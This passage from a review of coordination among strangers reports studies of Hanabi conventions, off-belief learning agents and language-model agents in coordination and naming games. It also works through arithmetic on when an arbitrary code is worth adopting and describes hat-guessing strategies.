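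Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the deck is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap, so a positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention. A player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed will have no gap with any partner, even if the partner's choices are informative.

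The gap was 26.2 percentage points in games between people. For off-belief agents, it rose steadily from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Under the literal reading, the higher levels took more risk, with an average failure probability of 24.1% compared with 7.8% at level 1, but they failed less often.

The measure also reflects the partner's behaviour. When people played with three older Hanabi programs, the literal risk of their plays was about 40% with each. Two of the programs choose hints to prompt a particular action, and with one of these, 14.4% of people's plays failed. With the third program, which does not choose hints this way, 34.4% failed.

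*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. Its human data came from 425 games on hanab.live. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and its last two rows overlap with the others.

| Situation in which a player plays a card | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
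| Right after a colour hint on that card | 40.4% | 40.3 | 29.0% | 40.9 |
| Right after a rank hint on that card | 24.3% | 11.9 | 24.5% | 20.1 |
| Some time after a hint on that card | 33.7% | 6.4 | 41.1% | 16.8 |
| Right after a colour hint on a different card | 0.28% | 13.7 | 2.64% | 61.3 |
| Right after a rank hint on a different card | 0.19% | 10.3 | 1.33% | 41.1 |

The rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable accounts for about three quarters of the gap at level 5. At level 1, the gap was one point and colour hints carried almost no such meaning. The rule treats all colours alike, and it emerges through successive levels of inference without any arbitrary choice of colour. People use it just as effectively.

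People also use the finesse, a convention that the agents almost never use, in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another card from an agreed position. In 193 cases, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint on a different card. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse because a player at each level interprets a hint as if a player at the level below had given it. Players at the lower levels hint about a card only to convey information about that card, so a player at the next level has no reason to play a different one.

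Like the all-colours hint, a finesse favours no colour but depends on a position that players must have agreed on. The players had learned it, since the site's community publishes and teaches its conventions. The gap was 22.1 points even for pairs with only one recorded game together, whose members had played at most two games in the data. Many such pairs were probably near-strangers who had studied the same system. Players from outside this community might show a much smaller gap.

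Both people and the higher-level agents relied most on conventions in the middle of the game. For level 5 agents, the gap between literal risk and the actual failure rate was 6.8 points in the first five turns and peaked at 36.7 points from turn 20. People's gap started higher, at 18.3 points, reached a similar peak of 39.2, and stayed above the agents' late in the game. Agents failed at about the same low rate throughout, so the changes in their gap reflect how much literal risk they were willing to take.

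Even when the gap is large, a team may lose few points without the convention. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it. The agents mostly played the card a turn later, and their score fell by only 2.03 points. When the researchers barred them from ever playing a card known only by its colour, their score fell by 5.77 points.

These results also matter for tests that use agents trained to imitate people. An agent trained to copy 1,700 human games learned the colour-hint rule but not the finesse. The gap was 61.3 points for people and slightly negative for the agent. An agent trained on far more games might do better, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test those that Dizdarević and colleagues built from more than 100,000 games.

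### Is the starting policy itself a convention?

Off-belief agents coordinate because their designers chose the same starting policy π₀, and one could object that this choice is itself a convention. The uniqueness theorem does not refute this objection, because it holds for every π₀. If two designers started from a policy in which a blue hint means "play your second card", their agents would both interpret blue hints that way and coordinate perfectly. This agreement would be arbitrary in the same way as sharing the random weights of a tie-breaking network.

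Random play is much easier to defend as a starting point. It favours no colour and attaches no meaning to any hint, and designers can describe it in a few words that apply to every game. They do not even have to agree on its details, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, any π₀ that ignores private information leads to the same beliefs and so to the same level-1 policy. A designer who starts from "always discard the first card" would in theory end up with the same agent as one who starts from random play, setting aside the problem of forming beliefs about moves that never occur.

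Designers must also agree on how many levels to train. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 with level 5, the team averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. Level 5 treated level 1's colour hints as signals to play, and 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with about 1% in self-play. Mismatches among levels 2 to 5 did little harm, and every pairing averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points. The choice of temperature can also change the result, as can the order of players when moves are simultaneous.

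Researchers' definition of zero-shot coordination already includes some agreement of this kind. Wolski and colleagues describe it as letting designers agree on the algorithm but not communicate otherwise. The objection therefore applies to other-play too, because designers must agree to use it and agree on which symmetries count. The objection is stronger against off-belief learning if small differences in implementation lead to different agents. Wolski and colleagues found no such problem for other-play in Yokai, but they did not test off-belief learning, where each level inherits the errors of the one below.

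Agreeing on a method takes far less coordination than agreeing on what every hint means in every game, because one method covers many games. But it doesn't help with a partner who adopted another method. A level-4 off-belief agent and a rank-hinting other-play agent each score about 24 with their own training partners, but 14.46 when paired with each other.

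## Do language-model agents avoid arbitrary signals?

The agents in the earlier experiments learned each game by trial and error and had no names for its parts. An agent built on a language model reads the rules in words, and it has learned from its training text that "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and that 0 usually means off. A model from another developer has learned the same things from much of the same text. Options with equal rewards can therefore have shared labels, so one premise of the argument for respecting symmetry no longer holds.

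An arbitrary signal would be safe if every model used these labels in the same way, but models that all look for a "natural" choice can still clash. Two options usually differ in several ways at once, and each difference suggests its own ordering.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same answer without communicating. They used multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. When told just to pick an answer, models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to match a partner, models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. This suggests that models agree partly because they give similar answers even when they aren't told to match a partner. Agreement was much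 higher among models from the same family.

More reasoning did not improve agreement. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option. Position was not a shared label, because the researchers had shuffled the list and a partner might see a different order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised agreement to the human level or above.

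### Text agents, code agents and nine games

Hayler and colleagues tested two common ways of turning a language model into a player. A text agent receives the rules, its role and what it has observed, and returns one action at a time. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a Python program that plays every role. In the prompts, the researchers told the agent that it would meet independently developed partners and asked it to play in a way that suits them.

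The researchers scored each program when paired with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models. A text agent has no fixed program, so self-play means pairing two separate instances of one model in different roles, and these instances can fail to coordinate.

The main experiments used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games as text agents:

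- The cat-and-dog game.
- Two ten-round versions of it, with coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light. In the harder version, the sender presses a button without knowing which shape the receiver will see.
- Two versions of Tiny Hanabi, in which a player's move can signal a hidden card.
- A narrow tunnel and a fragile bridge, where two agents have to decide who goes first.
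- Two matching games. One has five levers, numbered differently for each player, and lasts ten rounds. The other is a single choice from a large payoff table with many equally good matches.

Both models failed often in seven of the nine games, even with a partner running the same model. They did better in the tunnel and lever games.

### A signal that each model calls natural

In the original cat-and-dog game, strangers do best if Alice reveals the pet, which earns a safe 5 points. Most of the leading models that Hayler and colleagues tested often signalled with the light instead.

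In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat because switching on a light is an action and the cat is the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog, as an active warning, and never considered bailing out. The team lost 10 points.

Gemini used its code so consistently that it coordinated well with itself. Other models had no stable code. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals. A light that is always on gives Bob no information about the animal, so if he guesses, he is right half the time and earns 0 on average. Two instances of Grok averaged −0.75, within the margin of error of 0.

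This failure differs from the clash between two trained self-play teams. Alice turns the light on for both animals, so she doesn't break the symmetry between them. The team loses points because Bob interprets the light as if it indicated one of them.

GPT-5.2 revealed the pet about three quarters of the time, and two instances of it averaged 4.5 points. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. As Alice they revealed the pet, and as Bob they bailed out if they saw only the light.

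Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the models' weak reasoning about what a partner will believe and partly to their not recognising that no convention exists, but the experiments do not separate the two causes. The models also seemed strongly averse to the 5-point penalty for revealing, even though they could see that revealing led to a safe gain.

### Identical copies, German and coloured lights

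A model that always arrives at the same code could use it safely with a copy of itself. The researchers therefore told the models that their partner was an identical instance, but coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 now revealed the pet in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed dogs around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they guessed more often and bailed out less. The models behaved as if they shared a natural code with their copies, but most of them did not share one.

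Hayler and colleagues made two other changes that left the rewards the same. In one version, they replaced the signals "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light. In another, they translated the whole description into German. A player who reasoned only from the structure of the game would behave the same way in every version.

With coloured lights, the GPT models revealed the pet more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Qwen3-14B bailed out more often as Alice, and even more often in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini still played badly in every version. The small models' good play therefore depended partly on the wording, so it is weak evidence that they understood the problem.

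Translation can also change any code based on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Two agents that read the same website in different languages could follow the same ordering rule and arrive at opposite codes.

### Do newer models and longer reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three newer models revealed the pet at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

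| Model playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but revealed the pet far less often. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the pet in all 20 games it played as Alice with four different models. It scored exactly 5 every time, which is possible only by revealing.

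For GPT-5 mini, higher reasoning effort lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86. The researchers found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a convention and assume that their partner shared it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores at the three effort levels differ by little more than the margin of error. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played markedly worse with no reasoning at all.

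### When alphabetical order helps

In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before responding. If both choose B, they earn 8 regardless of their cards. They can earn 10 every time only if the first player signals which card they hold.

Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs in one version of the game so that two opposite codes work equally well. The first player can use A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Methods that rely only on the game's structure cannot choose between the codes, so they get 8. Most of the language models chose A for 1 and C for 2, because this puts letters and numbers in the same order. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when paired.

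In the original version, only the reverse code, B for card 1 and A for card 2, guarantees 10. The payoffs therefore favor this code, although alphabetical order suggests the opposite one. GPT-5.2 used the reverse code. Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural and calculated would earn 9 on average. When GPT-5.2 played A to signal card 2, Claude would have taken it to mean card 1. Programs by different models averaged 6.48, less than they would have earned by always choosing B.

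| Game for code agents | Program with itself | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Cat-and-dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ten rounds, visible signals | 96.33 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Ten rounds, shuffled signals | 73.40 | 51.21 | 50 |

In the cat-and-dog game, the payoffs favour neither ordering of the signals, and programs used different ones. Many put the cat first and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Strict alphabetical order would also put "off" first.

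The ten-round game with visible signals produced three incompatible rules. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt, which listed the square before the circle and blue before red, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the lever in the first round, then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed". If Grok's program sends and Gemini's receives, they lose 10 points every round because neither adapts.

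Different models scored higher together when a hidden shuffle prevented them from using names as a code and they had to work out each shape's meaning from earlier rounds. The margins of error are wide, at about 14 points with visible signals and 6 with shuffled ones, but the result suggests that labels can hurt performance by giving agents an apparent reason not to learn from each other.

### Choosing between a label and a reward

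Hayler and colleagues also designed a lever game in which one lever gives a reward of 1.01 and a big red arrow points to another that gives 1. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the highest-reward option in both this game and a related one, while the others varied.

It is debatable whether choosing the arrow is a mistake. If a share r of partners choose it, a player earns r on average by doing the same and 1.01(1 − r) by choosing the other lever, so the arrow is the better choice once just over half of partners choose it. Because the rewards are so close, the players mainly need to agree on whether to choose by reward or by label, and the models had no shared rule for that.

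### Hint-guess and the small version of Hanabi

Text agents did much better in hint-guess, where one player shows a card to indicate another and both can use the resemblance between cards. Hayler and colleagues report that text agents scored about as well as the people in the earlier study. The researchers also tested four models in situations where the best hint was an exact match, a partial match, a card that made sense only by elimination, or a combination of partial matching and elimination. All four gave the hint a person would give in every game of the first three kinds and in 94% of games of the fourth.

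Even here, a model sometimes replaced an obvious meaning with a code of its own. In one game, Grok 4.1 Fast showed the card 1B because the target was 1B. GPT-5.4 reasoned that, in an efficient code, that hint would refer to a different card, and guessed 1A.

Code agents did poorly in hint-guess. They sorted both hands and matched cards by position, and none of their programs used elimination. Code agents must choose a rule before seeing any cards, which may lead them to prefer a general signaling code over the obvious answer in each case, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

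Models can also infer an unusual signal when there is a reason for it. In one game, Alice sees whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline, then decides whether to jump. Jumping makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that he should pull the lever. Code agents from various models found this solution, while two standard training methods usually produce agents that never jump or pull the lever.

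Shared training text does not guarantee a shared convention. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, text agents often failed because only one player assumed the "Good Touch Principle", a convention among human players that every card a hint points out should eventually be playable. Gemini 3 Pro once gave a hint that pointed out two 1s, one of which duplicated a card already played. GPT-5.2 assumed that both were playable, played the duplicate and lost the team's only life. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that agents with high-entropy training reach in this version.

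### A written instruction against arbitrary conventions

In other-play, designers share a learning rule. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a written counterpart called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that developers could agree on and add to their agents' prompts.

In their hand-written version, the researchers state the argument from symmetry in plain words. They tell the agent to avoid actions that rely on an arbitrary convention, and to test for one by asking whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace it and, if the players are in symmetric positions, whether they could swap roles. They add that most policies rely on some convention, so the agent must judge whether it is arbitrary or essential.

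With this instruction, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in the cat-and-dog game. Without it, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Examples of good play from three other games raised that average to about 4.8, though this figure is uncertain because each pairing played only five games. Some pairs given examples still used clashing codes, which no pair did with the written instruction.

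The next table shows results for text agents in all nine games, without and with the instruction. A failure is a score at or below a threshold that the researchers set for each game.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | Grok 4.1 Fast: score | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten rounds, visible signals | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
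| Ten rounds, shuffled signals | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Fragile bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Large payoff table | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
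| Five levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. In the ten-round games, a total of 49.5 or less counts as a failure, and revealing every time earns 50, just enough to avoid one. The instruction led agents to reveal almost every time, so they avoided most failures but gave up much of their score. GPT-5.2's average score did not clearly rise in any game and fell in several.

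In the ten-round games, the instruction did harm mainly by preventing the agents from building a convention together as they played, even though later rounds would have made up for an early mistake. A pair that builds a code from the first round can expect about 90 points over ten rounds. Grok had averaged 95.8 with visible signals, probably because its two instances often used the same code from the start.

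Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it better than relying on brittle conventions that fail badly. They note that off-belief learning would have the same problem, because it also ignores any convention formed during play.

The instruction also discouraged some useful shared labels. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes, the average score for programs by different models playing together fell from 9.53 to 7.10 with the instruction, below the safe option's 8. In self-play, programs by Gemini and DeepSeek now took the safe option, while those by other models still earned more by signalling, so the models no longer followed one rule. For code agents, the instruction clearly narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play only in the cat-and-dog game and the lever game with the red arrow.

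The researchers then automated the search for a better instruction. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text over 20 steps, and a script kept the versions that improved play between separately written Grok programs in the cat-and-dog and bridge games. Before the test, a second model call revised each program to follow the instruction. The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one and does not mention symmetry. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several of the ways a partner might plausibly interpret them, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

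This version helped Grok as a text agent more than the hand-written one did, even though the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved cooperation between programs written by different models. Neither helped text agents in the small version of Hanabi.

### Conventions that form over many meetings

Agents that meet repeatedly do not need to agree on a code beforehand. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent saw only its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a larger group.

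With three of the four models, the whole group used the same letter by the 15th round. The fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every language model that reached a convention did so two to 28 times as fast as a standard mathematical model of the naming game.

Language-model agents largely avoided the ambiguity over whether a match means "repeat" or "switch", on which Treutlein and colleagues' other-play agents had divided almost evenly. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that, with two letters to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a first success and switched 97.3% of the time after a first failure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) found that the choices of Gemini 2.0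 Flash agents fitted fictitious play, a rule by which a player responds to what partners have done most often.

Language models may follow such rules because their training text describes them. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models could recognise the coordination game and identify repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that this ability cannot explain agreement across a whole group. Every model they questioned described the game as having a single opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would not have agreed.

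The dispute is about whether group conventions arise from interaction. Knowledge from training text helps strangers coordinate if both partners have it. A shared habit of repeating what worked lets them build a code after they meet.

### Do separate groups arrive at the same convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that separate groups settled on some letters more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable to the models. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always chose A, because individual agents already preferred it. The imbalance also appeared in groups whose members showed no preference at first.

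Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M picked each about equally often in their first two interactions. After two failures, however, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. These figures would be equal if the agents' strategy treated the two letters symmetrically. Differences like this push a group towards M, but a test of a single agent's first choice would not reveal them.

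*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied larger groups by recording how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then simulating agents with those probabilities. Larger groups made more predictable choices. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose the more popular word rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. Two separate groups would therefore choose the same word about 53% of the time at the smallest size and always at the largest.

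In Skyrms's populations, chance determined which code the population adopted. In a large enough group of language-model agents, the model's small biases outweigh chance, so separate groups running the same model arrive at the same word. Groups running different models can arrive at different words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

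Which agents meet can also change the word they settle on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, the winner depended on the network. GPT-4o agents almost always settled on "tall" over "short" when everyone could meet, but on "short" in at least 94.5% of runs when each agent had only four neighbours.

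Some groups never reach a common convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 Gemini agents on networks where each agent had three neighbours. On networks with tightly connected clusters, several local conventions tended to survive. A longer memory made these groups settle sooner, but into separate conventions. On networks without such clusters, a longer memory made groups settle more slowly.

Committed agents, which never change their choice, can also overturn a group's convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change everyone else's choice. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when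 they had the fewest connections.

### Repeated meetings between people and models

Repeated interaction helps less when partners interpret things differently. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play 50 rounds of a game with ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One player described a figure, the other tried to pick it out, and both saw whether the choice was right. The players took turns describing, and each figure came up five times.

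| Pair | Correct, first ten rounds | Correct, last ten rounds | Words per description, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | in between, about 30 at the end |

Two copies of GPT-5 started badly but became nearly perfect, so they learned from the interaction and did not rely only on being the same model. They mostly described the arrangement of shapes, while most human descriptions used an analogy, such as "the ice skater". People also shortened their descriptions over time, which GPT-5 hardly did.

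When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse words that had worked than words that had failed. When it was paired with another copy of itself, it reused successful descriptions more than failed ones.

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its messages as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as human ones, and accuracy in mixed pairs improved slightly. Pairs of people were still clearly more accurate and reused more of each other's words. The researchers suggest that partners also need to see the figures in similar ways, because a short name helps only if both connect it with the same picture.

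## When is breaking a symmetry worth the loss?

Partners who share a code can score higher than partners who avoid arbitrary choices, but either one loses points whenever they play with someone who doesn't know the code. Whether the code is worth having depends on how often that happens.

Suppose a share p of partners follow the same convention by design. With them the code earns M, and with everyone else it earns X on average. A symmetry-respecting policy earns S. Breaking the symmetry pays if

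pM + (1 − p)X > S

which is the same as p > (S − X)/(M − X).

### How many partners have to know the code

In the cat-and-dog game, partners who share a code earn 10 points, and strangers who each use their own code average 0. If revealing the pet subtracts 3 points, the symmetric policy of revealing it earns 7, so Alice should signal only if the probability p that Bob shares her code is above 0.7. If revealing subtracts 8 points, the symmetric policy earns 2 and the threshold falls to 0.2.

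Both figures assume the remaining partners are evenly split between the two codes. The threshold changes if Alice expects a different mix of strangers.

| Partners who do not follow the convention | Threshold if revealing subtracts 3 | Threshold if revealing subtracts 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half use each code | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All use the opposite code | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| All bail out when they see only the light | 0.67 | 0.11 |

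These thresholds apply to Alice, who can still choose to reveal. Once Bob sees only a light, he can either guess or bail out for 1 point. If a share p of the partners who signal follow his code and the rest are evenly divided, guessing earns 10p points on average, so he should guess whenever p is above 0.1. With p at 0.5 and a penalty of 3, a player should reveal as Alice but trust the signal as Bob.

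In two-player Hanabi, arbitrary conventions help much less. Forkel and colleagues' low-entropy agents scored 24.51 with training partners and 15.45 with partners they hadn't trained with, while their high-entropy agents scored 24.48 and 24.45. The conventions therefore gain 0.03 points with a partner that shares them and lose 9 points with one that doesn't. If p is the probability that a partner shares them, they raise the average score only when 0.03p > 9(1 − p). This requires p above about 0.997, or fewer than about one game in 300 with a partner that doesn't share them.

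There may be no gain, since each of the two self-play scores has a standard error of 0.02. The loss is also uncertain, because Forkel and colleagues report a second figure for low-entropy agents playing with strangers, 22.78, which gives a threshold of about 0.982.

The calculation compares a population where everyone trains with low entropy to one where everyone trains with high entropy, so it suits designers who are choosing a method together. A designer who switches alone also needs to know how a high-entropy agent plays with low-entropy strangers, which these four scores don't measure.

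With five players, p is the probability that all of them share the code. If each of a player's four partners knows the code with probability 0.99, all four know it only 96% of the time. Compared with the better of the two high-entropy networks, the low-entropy conventions gain 0.36 points when all the players share them and lose about 23 points among strangers, so they are worth using only if p is above 0.985.

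In a closed team, whose members never play with outsiders, p is 1 and any code that raises the score is worth having. Publishing a code raises p by letting outsiders learn it. Partners can also raise p after they meet if they can talk before playing or play several rounds. At a first meeting without any of these, p is 0 and only S and X matter, which favours the symmetric policy in both games.

### Hat-guessing codes

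The best argument for arbitrary codes comes from Hanabi with more players, where one hint can inform the whole table. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or blue hat, see every hat except their own, and take turns guessing their own colour aloud. If everyone guesses at random, 2.5 people are right on average.

They can do much better if they agree on a code. The first person says "blue" if the other four are wearing an odd number of blue hats, and "red" if the number is even. Each of the other four can see three of those hats, so someone who hears "red" and sees one blue hat must be wearing the second. The first guess is right half the time and the other four are always right, for an average of 4.5 correct guesses.

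In Hanabi, a player's hand takes the place of the hat. Cox and colleagues' recommendation strategy gives every four-card hand a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding the first, second, third or fourth. Fixed priorities determine the number, so everyone who sees a hand assigns it the same one.

The player who gives the hint adds up the numbers assigned to the other four hands and takes the remainder after division by 8. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. The specific rank or colour named makes no difference.

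Suppose the four hands have the numbers 0, 4, 0 and 2. The sum is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. The owner of the hand numbered 4 sees that the other three add up to 2, calculates 6 − 2 = 4, and should discard the first card. The owner of the hand numbered 2 sees a total of 4, calculates 6 − 4 = 2, and should play the third card. The other two players work out their numbers the same way, so one hint tells each of the four players what to do.

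The information strategy uses the same arithmetic to identify cards. For each hand, the players work out which card is most likely to be playable and divide its possible identities into eight groups. A hint tells each player which group their card belongs to. Two hints about the same card always identify it, unless the team no longer needs that card.

Cox and colleagues simulated a million games with each strategy. For comparison, they also simulated players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

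| Strategy, five players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 23.00 | 16% |
| Information | 24.68 | 76% |
| Cheating | 24.87 | 91% |

The information strategy scores only 0.19 points less than the cheats, and it never plays a wrong card. It also beats the high-entropy agents' best five-player result, which was 23.73 with training partners. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes a program by Jeff Wu that uses the same idea and gets a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games. The method has no advantage in a two-player game, because each hint has only one receiver.

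Only some of these codes break a symmetry of Hanabi. The recommendation strategy chooses its instructions by rank and position, so renaming the colours leaves it unchanged. Its matching of the eight kinds of hint to the eight numbers is still arbitrary, because all 8! = 40,320 possible matchings would work equally well. The information strategy does break the symmetry between colours, because the players must list a card's possible identities in an agreed colour order.

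A stranger who took these hints literally, or used another of the 40,320 orders, would misread them. Cox and colleagues did not test their strategies with strangers, so the score in that case, X, is unknown. If X were zero, the information strategy would score 0.95 points more than the high-entropy agents when the whole table knew the code and 23.59 points less when it didn't. To break even, the whole table would have to know the code in about 96% of games, which is easy for a closed team but nearly impossible for players who meet at random.

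### Programs written by the same language model

Hayler and colleagues point out that providers may train a model to work well with instances of itself, for example when it delegates parts of a task to copies. A developer who runs many copies of one language model might expect them to form a closed team, but in some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, models from different providers work together.

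Their experiments with code agents show how much having the same model write both players' programs helps in the cat-and-dog game, where revealing subtracts 5 from the payoff. Each model wrote several programs separately. The table shows results for programs paired with others by the same model and with programs by other models.

| Model that wrote the program | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
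|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini's programs all used compatible codes. If the alternative is for everyone to reveal, which earns 5, they do better by signalling when more than 57% of their partners are other Gemini programs. For GPT-5.2 the threshold is about 64%.

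Claude's programs averaged 9.17 when each played both roles, but separately written ones were usually incompatible. A team of Claude copies would need to share one program, because using the same model did not produce the same code. The same-model figures come from only three pairs of programs per model, so they are a poor estimate of how often each model writes incompatible programs. But they show that developers have to test whether copies are compatible before relying on it.

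Even a perfectly closed team can perform worse if its designers keep a symmetry they could have broken. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two equally cautious cars can block each other. A company that controls both cars could prevent this with any priority rule, such as giving way to the car with the lower vehicle number.

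### A standard that strangers can learn

In much of the human data on Hanabi, players followed the H-Group conventions. The group behind them started in February 2016, according to its *About* page. Its players agree on the conventions at the start of a game, and anyone may adopt them.

H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* sets out how to interpret a hint:

- Every hint is about one card, the focus. If the hint points out the player's oldest unhinted card, which they call the chop, that card is the focus. Otherwise it is the leftmost of the newly hinted cards.
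- The hint means either "play this" or "save this". A player may save only a card on the chop, and only if it is a 5, certain 2s, or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs.
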